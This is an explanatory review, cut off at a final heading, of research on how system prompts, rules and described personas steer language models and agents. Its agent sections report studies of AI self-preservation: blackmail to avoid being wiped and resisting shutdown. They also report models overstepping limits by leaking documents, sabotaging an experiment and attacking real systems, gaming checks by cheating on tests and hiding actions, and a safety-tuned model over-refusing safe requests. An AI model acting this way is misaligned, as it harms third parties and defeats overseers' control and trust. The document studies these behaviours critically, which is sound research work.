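A second test used eight-turn conversations in which an English-speaking user kept asking the larger model for the next chapter of a story. Without a boost, the share of French fell from 0.90 in the first turn to between 0.81 and 0.87 afterwards, and 78% of conversations stayed in French throughout. With the four boosts that Xiang tried, between 84% and 91% did.

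However, each condition had only 32 conversations. The percentages correspond to 25 conversations without a boost and 27 to 29 with one. The standard error on the 78% alone is about seven points, so Xiang treats the results as trends. The drop within the conversations is also modest, which suggests that eight turns do little to weaken the instruction's effect, even in a very small model.

### Benchmarks with longer conversations

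Larger benchmarks are more demanding. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, in which a simulated user sets requirements such as an exact number of bullet points or a forbidden word. During the conversation, the user adds, changes and drops requirements, and also switches topics and returns to old ones. The conversation ends after the model fails three turns in a row, so better models are tested on longer conversations.

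Across 150 dialogues, GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of those turns. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest of the ten models, lasted 8.1 turns and met every requirement in 3.9. All ten models recovered poorly from failed turns, and even GPT-5 got the next turn right only 29% of the time.

Jia and colleagues also removed the system prompt for three of the models, on 50 dialogues. The figures are the average share of turns in which the model met every requirement:

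| Model | With system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.3% | 43.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.7% | 37.5% |

Gemini, the strongest of the three, also lost almost five turns of conversation. The researchers conclude that a general prompt anchors capable models but seems to hinder Llama. The difference for Llama was only two points, which could easily be noise. The comparison did not include GPT-5, the overall leader. The prompt only outlined the task, and the user supplied the requirements. The test therefore shows that general guidance can help throughout a long conversation, but not how long a model keeps following a particular rule in the prompt.

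*RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that question, since it gives a model a role and then pushes the model to abandon it. It uses spoken conversations written for 310 roles, averaging 21.6 turns. Some turns depend on facts established earlier, and others challenge the role's identity, knowledge or limits. A judge model checks each reply against criteria written for that turn.

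The best of nine systems used Qwen3.5-27B to write replies, with separate software to transcribe the user's speech and voice the answers. On average, it first broke its persona at turn 10.4 and first failed a safety criterion at turn 11.6. The worst system, PersonaPlex, first broke its persona at turn 5.6. With the same speech software, larger Qwen models kept their persona longer. The first break came at turn 6.0 for the model with 2 billion parameters, 7.6 for the one with 4 billion and 9.1 for the one with 9 billion.

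A system can break its persona for the first time partway through a conversation even if the role's influence never weakens, so these numbers don't show when that influence fades. Suppose a system had the same 8% chance of breaking its persona on every turn. In conversations of 21.6 turns, the average first failure would come at about turn 10.4, counting conversations without a failure at their full length, as Wang and colleagues do. This matches the result for the best system. RoleBreak shows that prompted roles break easily under pressure, but to show decay it would need to compare similar challenges placed early and late in conversations.

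### Remembering a rule and following it

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, expected models to lose track of early information in long conversations, but did not find this. They gave the models 12 facts or rules at the start, such as a project's codename or an order never to reveal a secret key. In each later turn, they added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text, then asked for a summary of the session or an answer that depended on the original facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when the researchers stopped at turn 142, and a DeepSeek model had all 12 right after 200 turns.

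GPT-4o often repeated the original facts word for word in its summaries, so recent copies were always available. The originals were by then a tiny fraction of the text, which would suggest trouble if only the token count mattered. The test also mostly measured recall. Finding a codename in a long text is easier than following a rule in every sentence one writes, and Ma and Liu caution that their result covers only simple retrieval. In another of their experiments, which involved no long conversation, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay.

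Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested recall of a rule separately from compliance with it. Each of their dialogues introduces one lasting rule, continues with related requests that don't repeat it, and then tests the model at a depth of 3 to 12 turns. When a model failed, they copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to state the rule in the copy, so that the question could not serve as a reminder in the original conversation.

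In 70 of 79 failures (88.6%), the model could state the rule it had just broken. One model, told to answer only in numbered lists of exactly three items, gave three considerations in prose and then added a remark. A recall test like Ma and Liu's would miss most of these failures.

Averaged over seven models, the success rate fell only slightly with conversation length, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. The differences between models were much larger, from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Results for longer conversations were mixed. In one small pilot, GPT-5.4 fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, but in another, restricted to rules about numbers, format and logic, it scored 91.7% at both turns. All six models in the second pilot could still state the rules about numbers at turn 50, but they complied only 79.2% of the time. All five failures involved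 counting something within the reply, which looks more like difficulty carrying out the rules than forgetting them.

Some of the apparent decay also comes from the conversation's content. *IHDec* (2026) reports that models followed system instructions least well in long conversations where users had contradicted those instructions twice, because the history then contained examples of the opposite behaviour. In 2025 work summarised in *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), Dongre and colleagues found that drift settled at a stable level instead of growing indefinitely.

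One remedy is to repeat the instruction. Zhu and Yuan found that placing the active rule before each turn recovered 62% of the lost compliance, using about 13% more tokens. *DIAL* (2026) combines repetition with a trained control that strengthens a chosen concept in a model's output. The control preserved the concept better than a prompt did when the conversation specified it only once, and the two together preserved it best when every turn restated it. But repeating an outdated rule can lead models to follow it. When the user had changed or withdrawn a rule and the reminder still contained the old version, models followed the old version in 26 of 35 cases, compared with one when they had only the conversation.

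### The default assistant pulls against the prompt

A prompt can also be too weak from the first turn. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model that is told to play a six-year-old but, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. They attribute this to post-training, which inclines models so strongly to be knowledgeable and helpful that they remain so even when prompted otherwise.

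Their method, a form of contrastive decoding, turns the strength of a system prompt into a dial. At each step the model computes logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of every possible next token. The method computes them twice, once with the desired system prompt (z_sys) and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant" (z_def). It then chooses the next token from

p = softmax( z_sys + α( z_sys − z_def ) )

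Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The difference z_sys − z_def is the change the prompt makes, and α (unrelated to Xiang's α) sets how much of that change to add again. At α = 0 the model behaves as usual.

Suppose only two tokens could begin the child's answer, with these invented scores:

| Next token | Score with child prompt | Score with default prompt | Combined score at α = 1 |
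|---|---|---|---|
| "1,538" | 3 | 5 | 3 + (3 − 5) = 1 |
| "Really" | 2 | 1 | 2 + (2 − 1) = 3 |

With the child prompt alone, the model picks "1,538" with a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. The prompt moves both scores in the right direction, but not far enough to change which answer is more likely. At α = 1, the probability of "1,538" falls to 12%, and the model will probably start with "Really" instead.

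The same thing happens in tests. When told to act as a student who is bad at mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B still solved 91% of a set of school problems, but it solved only 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. General damage to the model explains little of this, because it still solved 90% at α = 1 when told to act as a good student, though only 75.5% at α = 2. The prompt had evidently shifted the model's probabilities towards the weak student all along, but the model's default behaviour had outweighed the shift.

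Dong and colleagues found that the best value of α depended on how far the prompt departed from ordinary helpfulness. Formatting rules worked best with α between 0.5 and 1, and often worked less well at 2. Prompts to refuse help or feign incompetence needed a higher α. A description that agrees with a model's training therefore needs a lower α than one that opposes it, even if both are equally easy to write.

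Increasing α also made some models apply the prompt too broadly. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer questions only within one field, raising α from 0 to 2 increased its refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 18% to 81%. But its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 99% to 44%, although the researchers described acceptance as stable. Replacing the default prompt with one that described the unwanted behaviour, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, largely avoided this problem. At α = 3, Llama then refused 63% of off-topic questions and accepted 96% of legitimate ones. It still refused only 5% of off-topic questions written to trick it.

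These were single-turn tests, so they don't show whether the dial would hold a persona in place over a long conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that models also drift away from their trained default, the usual assistant persona, in long conversations, especially when the user is emotionally vulnerable or asks the model to reflect on itself.

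## Rules in the system prompt when an agent's goal conflicts with them

System prompts often give both a goal and a rule to an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as email. The agent may be unable to reach the goal without breaking the rule. Suppose the goal is to get a machine part to a factory by Friday and the rule forbids air freight, but no lorry can arrive in time. The agent might book a flight because it didn't consider the rule when planning. It might mention the rule and book the flight anyway, because it gives the deadline higher priority. Or it might decide that a courier company doesn't count as air freight, even though the courier uses planes.

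The part arrives by plane in each case, but the remedies differ. Repeating the rule should help an agent that didn't notice it. An agent that puts the deadline first needs to be told which instruction has priority. Reinterpretation is harder to prevent, because the agent can accept both the rule and its priority and still conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

### Safety rules with no competing goal

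Rules in a prompt can have a large effect when no goal opposes them. A small student experiment from CS 2881r, Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard, compared safety prompts with safety fine-tuning. It used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which had little safety training, and RealSafe-R1-8B, which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. The system prompts were a few sentences asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, a list of eight principles, thirty lines of detailed rules, and combinations of these.

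With suitable prompts, the first model refused harmful requests at a rate within 5% of RealSafe's, and it wrongly refused far fewer safe ones. RealSafe refused 98 to 100% of the difficult safe requests, such as how to write a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter, and the first model refused about half as many. On an easier set of safe requests, the first model refused between a fifth and a tenth as many as RealSafe.

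More detailed prompts didn't consistently work better. The principles and the rules performed about equally well, although the shortest prompt made the first model refuse more safe requests than with no prompt. The numbers are rough because each of the three runs used 400 refusal questions and the two models had different base models. RealSafe also seems unusually overcautious for a safety-trained model. The requests were ordinary questions, and refusing them didn't stop the model from completing a task of its own.

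### The email agent that faces replacement

In the agentic misalignment tests, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025, each of 16 leading models of the time acted as an email agent in an invented company. The agent could read company mail and send messages without a person's approval. In a typical version, the system prompt gave it a goal, such as serving American interests. The agent then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would wipe it at 5 p.m. that day. Other emails showed that Johnson was having an affair, so the agent could try to save itself by threatening to expose him.

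According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. The researchers also found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's plans could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Some models blackmailed Johnson even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal.

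The researchers then added explicit prohibitions to the system prompt. One of them, quoted by The Decoder, was "Do not spread non-business personal affairs or use them as leverage", which describes the blackmail almost exactly. These few lines of text had a large effect, cutting Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, but the model still often broke an explicit rule. A broader instruction to let ethical principles guide all decisions didn't eliminate the blackmail either.

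The models' written reasoning suggests they noticed the ethical problem but let other considerations outweigh it. Grok 3 Beta called blackmail "risky and unethical" but thought it might be the most effective option, given the threat and the lack of time. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a higher national security imperative justified breaking confidentiality. These remarks concern ethics and confidentiality in general, so they are weaker evidence of how the models treated the added prohibitions.

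The scenarios were also contrived, and the models sometimes recognised this. Claude chose blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was a test. The measured rates therefore depend partly on how convincing the scenario was.

These figures are for models from 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that later training brought the blackmail rate close to zero in newer Claude models. Written rules also work much better on some models than on others. In a later replication with 22 models, a safety instruction cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's blackmail rate from 95% to 10%, but DeepSeek Chat's rate was 72% without it and 74% with it.

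Newer models still override their operators in other simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a project lead had rejected a model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on this model, so the result doesn't show how Gemini compares with other models in general.

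### How a goal can outweigh a rule

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) concentrates on agents that understand a constraint but break it to improve a performance target. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, express this trade-off as a formula. The agent chooses the action a with the lowest value of

L(a) = P × F(a) + λ × V(a)

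F(a) is the agent's estimate of the probability that action a will fail to reach the goal. V(a) is 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the weight the agent gives to the rule. P is the pressure on the agent, which rises as the remaining work grows relative to the time or resources left. Urgent messages from the user also increase P.

Suppose obeying the rule leaves a 95% chance of failure and breaking it leaves a 5% chance. Breaking the rule gives the lower value of L once 0.9P exceeds λ. An agent could then follow a rule early in a task and break it near the deadline, even though neither the prompt nor the weight on the rule had changed. Jiang and colleagues offer the formula as a conceptual sketch, not as a way to calculate what a particular model will do.

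They also tested agents on tasks where the only feasible or efficient solution broke a rule, such as an urgent trip under a ban on air travel. When pressure rose from low to high, the average share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71.1% to 54.5%. Its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%, although justified refusals also counted as successes.

GPT-4o then rated how heavily each agent's reasoning rationalised its violations, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o itself scored 4.6, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 1.6. When GPT-4o had to check its plan for violations before acting, its score rose to 4.8. Jiang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning helps a model to construct excuses. The comparison is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since GPT-4o was grading its own reasoning. The result still gives developers a reason to test whether a self-check improves compliance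 before relying on it.

### Stating which instruction has priority

If an agent puts its goal ahead of a rule, the developer can say explicitly that the rule comes first. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, tested this with instructions to accept being shut down. Thirteen models were working on mathematics problems when they learned they would be shut down before finishing. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs.

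An instruction in the user's message to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction made clear that it applied even if the task was unfinished, and fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Palisade also found that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, although developers usually expect the system prompt to carry more authority. Geng, Li and colleagues separately tested six models and found that they struggled to rank instructions consistently, even when the conflict was only about formatting.

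A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown only because they were unsure which instruction to follow. The team wrote clearer instructions that also told the models how to comply. With these instructions, three models, not including Grok 4, stopped resisting, even when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied only one task, in which resisting shutdown did no serious harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

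Critics of the DeepMind explanation reply that the earlier instructions weren't very ambiguous. They also argue that an instruction about shutdown covers only shutdown, while an agent with a goal may find many other unwanted ways to pursue it. The models could give the rule priority when it was worded more clearly, but that doesn't show they would do the same in a conflict nobody had anticipated.

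*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale with coding tasks. It altered the automatic tests for programming problems to contradict the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. Every prompt included the rule "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", but the other instructions varied. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of one set of problems. The strictest prompt included instructions to stop and explain if a test was faulty, and not to shape the code to pass it. With that prompt, cheating fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

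The wording made much less difference on larger software projects, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 55% and 50%. Letting the models end the task by flagging it for a person worked better for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

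A rule that prohibits one way of cheating can leave an agent free to cheat in another. In one set of these projects, Claude models mostly changed the tests, which directly broke the rule. OpenAI's models often left the tests alone and wrote code that returned special answers for the exact cases being tested, which followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose.

### A false description of the surroundings

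A prompt that describes the situation wrongly can also change how a model applies its norms. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts set out a fictional scenario and stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, so the models had to judge this from the prompts' description of the situation.

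Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed the first three incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures. The models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew the strong form of this explanation and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

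Two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. To test this interpretation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in the results of only 1% of its actions.

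Trust in the prompt could justify some of this difference. If a prompt makes a model believe the odds are 999 to 1 that it is in a simulation rather than a real network, three independent observations that are each ten times as likely in a real network bring those odds only to about even. But Mythos 5 saw far more evidence than this, and its stated beliefs had little influence on what it did. With stronger evidence at one decision point, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, much as before.

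Mythos 5 changed course only when told outright in a message that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns. The model seems to have used the idea of a simulation partly as an excuse to continue, much as an agent might call a shipment "courier" to excuse air freight. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal states weakly support this interpretation, but the company considers them inconclusive.

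The internal research model was more sensitive to the content of its own reasoning. Near the end of its incident, it recognised a real company's name and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It stopped every time when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated. Permission to give up also helped, as it had in the coding tests. When the model had an approved way to end a broken exercise, it always used it within four turns of losing its original target.

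Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. It continued to engage with the target in 69% of reruns, and further evidence that the company was real only reduced this to 67%. Information about permission had a much larger effect. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, with the remaining engagement mostly limited to reading information, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

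Anthropic also tested how the position of a rule affected Mythos 5. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds, then varied how many turns the model took between reading the reminder and reaching the harmful action.

| Model turns after the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

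This decline is much faster than the rate at which instructions fade in ordinary conversations. It is unlikely to have happened because the model's attention was spread over more text, since three turns add little to a session that lasted many hours. Anthropic suspects momentum, meaning that the model's recent actions made it more likely to continue in the same direction. A reminder just before a risky action is therefore likely to work better than the same words at the start of a task.

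None of the reruns Anthropic describes removed the false statement from the original prompt, so they don't show how much of the behaviour that statement caused. Training may also have contributed, because many of Claude's training tasks are simulations, which could make a model too ready to assume it is in one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true in this case.

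In the blackmail tests, by contrast, Claude behaved better when it thought the situation was artificial. The results may differ because a suspected test of ethics gives a model a reason to behave well, while a simulated hacking exercise suggests that nobody would be harmed.

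## Described personalities and preferences in cooperation games

A system prompt can describe an agent as trusting or self-interested, for example, instead of giving it a rule. The description then has to affect choices it doesn't mention. Economic games are a convenient test of this because every choice affects the players' points, and researchers can compare the choices with what the description implies.

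### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, they earn these points:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. Repeating the game lets players reward and punish each other. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds against it, a player who always defects earns 14 points (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). A player who always cooperates earns 30, and one who defects only in the last round earns 32.

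If a model says on a questionnaire that it likes to cooperate, a repeated game shows whether it does so when cooperating lowers its score, and whether it stops when the opponent exploits it.

The personality a model reports on a questionnaire can differ from how it behaves. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models then did tasks adapted from psychology, such as deciding how many cards to turn over when some carry penalties. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

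Prompted personas had the same weakness. Describing a model as agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness, but had little consistent effect on whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. This test is demanding, though, because passing it requires a model to reproduce human psychology as well as follow the description. For example, self-disciplined people may turn over fewer cards, but the word "disciplined" doesn't imply this.

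### Personality scores in the prompt

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used the payoffs above. They first gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a Big Five questionnaire. All three scored about 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.7. The models then played ten-round games against five fixed strategies, with and without their own scores in the prompt.

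With their own questionnaire scores in the prompt, the models cooperated at least as much as before. GPT-5 had often defected in the last round without its scores, but with them it cooperated almost 100% of the time with opponents that cooperated or reciprocated. So the trait it reported in the questionnaire had not fully determined its play until that trait was included in the prompt.

The researchers then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. With agreeableness at 5, GPT-4o cooperated more even with opponents that always defected or moved at random, and earned less than under any other personality setting. GPT-5 was more selective about when it cooperated. The other four traits had little effect, apart from a weaker effect of extraversion in GPT-3.5-turbo.

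The result for low agreeableness is a caricature of the trait. The models were told to earn as many points as possible, but constant defection against tit-for-tat earns only 14 of a possible 32 points. A self-interested agent would have cooperated for most of the game.

The prompt's wording probably explains much of this. It described an agreeableness score of 1 as "highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational", and a score of 5 as "highly cooperative and trusting". These phrases almost name the moves, whereas the descriptions of the other traits don't mention cooperation. The experiment also didn't test any agreeableness scores between 1 and about 4.2, so it can't show whether a moderately low score would have had a moderate effect.

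### Comparing described personalities with real ones

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, described traits on a finer scale of nine levels, from "extremely low" to "extremely high". Their models played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Agreeable people and open people are more likely to accept unfair offers. Models described as agreeable also accepted more of them, but models described as open accepted fewer. The effect of a trait rose steadily with its level only in GPT-4.

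The researchers also simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. More agreeable people tend to give stronger shocks, but models described as more agreeable gave weaker ones. GPT-4o stopped at level 5.5 on average when the prompt described it as highly agreeable, compared with 29.4 with no described personality and 33.9 with very low agreeableness. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the trait acted as a proxy for how good or evil the character was. The models seem to have followed the everyday meaning of the adjectives, which includes kindness, rather than the statistical pattern in people, where agreeableness includes going along with authority.

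Descriptions can have large effects when their adjectives relate directly to the task. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) described models as extremely irresponsible, lazy and careless, among other things, which lowered their scores on several safety benchmarks and a test of general knowledge by amounts that varied between models.

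### Training on an explicit preference

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, compared describing a preference to a model with training the model on it. They used a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs.

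The first system prompts described the agent either as purely self-interested or as balancing self-interest with a moral concern about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. With either prompt, GPT-4o still cooperated a great deal and responded little to the payoffs.

They then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each. Every example contained a description of the agent, a game, and a worked solution that maximised

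u(x, ŷ) = (1 − κ) Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) π(ζ) + κ Σ η(x, x, ζ) π(ζ)

Here x is the agent's strategy, ŷ is its belief about the opponent's strategy, and each sum runs over the possible courses of play ζ. The agent earns π(ζ) points if ζ occurs, which has probability η. The first sum is the agent's expected score if the opponent plays ŷ, and the second is its expected score if the opponent also plays x. The weight κ is 0 for the self-interested agent and 0.5 for the moral one.

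In one training example, two cooperators earn 81 points each and two defectors earn 38 each. When only one player defects, the defector earns 90 and the cooperator 34. The agent believes that 28% of opponents respond to cooperation by cooperating, and 11% respond to defection by cooperating. If it moves first, it can expect 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting. Even the self-interested agent should therefore cooperate.

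Both agents cooperate when they move first and defect when the opponent has defected. They differ when they move second and the opponent has cooperated. The table applies the formula to both options, assuming an equal chance of moving first or second.

| Reply to cooperation | Score against the expected opponent | Score if both players used this strategy | Moral agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
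| Defect | 51.16 | 62.00 | 56.58 |
| Cooperate | 49.68 | 81.00 | 65.34 |

The self-interested agent considers only the first column of scores, so it defects. The moral agent cooperates, as it would for any κ above about 0.07.

After training, the self-interested version never cooperated as second mover, while the moral version returned cooperation 89% of the time. The moral version's choices also depended on the payoffs. It always returned cooperation under five of the six sets of payoffs, but did so only 32% of the time under the sixth. In that game, two cooperators earned 45 points each, while a defector and a cooperator earned 90 and 10, an average of 50. Returning cooperation would therefore lower the average score if everyone followed the same strategy.

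The self-interested version also learned from its training demonstrations to always open with cooperation, even when its own stated beliefs made this a bad choice for it. In one game, those beliefs implied about 50 points for defecting and 27.5 for cooperating. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many games in which opening with cooperation was correct.

The comparison also favours training because the prompts included no formula or procedure, and the 20-character limit on answers left GPT-4o little room to work anything out. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, behaved much like the self-interested agent without any fine-tuning. The worked solutions used in fine-tuning may therefore have taught a calculation as well as a preference. The need for calculation could also help explain why GPT-4o stopped cooperating when Sakai and colleagues called it confrontational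 but continued when Lu and colleagues called it self-interested. "Confrontational" directly suggests a move, while a self-interested player has to work out which move benefits it most.

### Trained cooperation under a hostile prompt

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose cooperation and to argue for it. They used the Red-Black Game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two teams of five discuss each move and then vote. Teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. Replacing one team member with this copy raised cooperation to 62.2%. When the copy could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was 38%.

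How often the models cooperated depended on what they were trained on. Teams made up entirely of the cooperative copy cooperated 95.6% of the time, compared with 31% for teams of models fine-tuned on general reasoning.

The trained copy was more effective than Kimi-K2 with a cooperative prompt, but less effective than Gemini 3.1 Pro with one. Hsing and colleagues argue that a prompt can specify what to do, while training can teach a model how to persuade. The Gemini result limits this argument, because a model that already knows how to persuade may need only the prompt.

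A prompt that opposed the training gave stronger evidence of a lasting disposition. In a survival simulation called Sugarscape, agents must trade sugar and spice with their neighbours to avoid starving. The researchers gave trained and unmodified agents the same prompt describing them as exploiters. The trained agents, whose training had included only the Red-Black Game, completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified agents. On a scale from −1 (self-interest) to 1 (altruism), the trained agents' recorded leaning rose by only 0.046 from −0.8. Hsing and colleagues present this as a shift in the agents' beliefs, but it is tiny compared with the difference in behaviour.

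### Surrogate goals in bargaining

A preference is harder to convey in a prompt if few texts describe it, as with a surrogate goal. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking a business unless the business leaves a market. The owner could give the business's AI agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refused to leave the market and the rival burned the money, the business would not be harmed.

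For this to work, the agent must give in to both threats equally often. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could, using 101 pairs of matching threats. The score was the average of (p′ − p)², where p is the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the ordinary threat and p′ is the probability that the modified model gives in to the burning threat. A score of zero would be perfect.

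They compared three main approaches:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and gave examples of how to recognise the relevant threats.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to respond to burning threats as a model had responded to the matching ordinary threats. In two versions, these responses never mentioned surrogate goals.
- A three-step procedure used separate calls to detect a burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation.

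Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if it has information that burning money won't hurt the user. In the three-step procedure, the deciding model receives only the translated threat. The basic version uses only prompts, which suggests that a description can work better when divided into small tasks. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024, and newer models might follow the simple prompt more closely.

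### Probabilities stated and performed

Suppose the bargaining agent should give in to a threat 20% of the time. This policy takes one sentence to describe, but a model could repeat the sentence correctly and still refuse every time. Separate conversations share no memory, so the model can't count its earlier choices, and the 20% has to come from the probabilities it assigns to its next tokens.

Language models are bad at producing random answers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on drawing one random number at a time from a named distribution and on open requests such as naming a random city. On the open requests, Gemma 3 27B gave only about six different answers per hundred attempts.

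The researchers fine-tuned the models on 24 kinds of distribution, using two methods. One trained the models on many numbers drawn from the correct distribution. The other trained them to match the correct probability for every next token. Suppose the possible answers are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The model should start with "1" half the time. After "1", it should write "0" with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and "2" with probability 0.6.

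Both methods typically cut the error by a factor of two to four on 12 kinds of distribution not used in training. The token-probability method raised the number of distinct answers Gemma gave to open requests to about 40 per hundred. String Seed of Thought, a prompting technique in which a model produces a random string and then reasons from it to an answer, helped some models but was less reliable and less effective overall.

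The training substantially lowered scores on school arithmetic problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models reason less. They also note that a random number generator is cheaper and exact when someone can write the distribution down.

These results count against the claim that describing a pattern is enough to instil it in a model. Models may still learn describable patterns easily, since the token-probability method needed only 189 training updates.

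### Documents about the people who use AI
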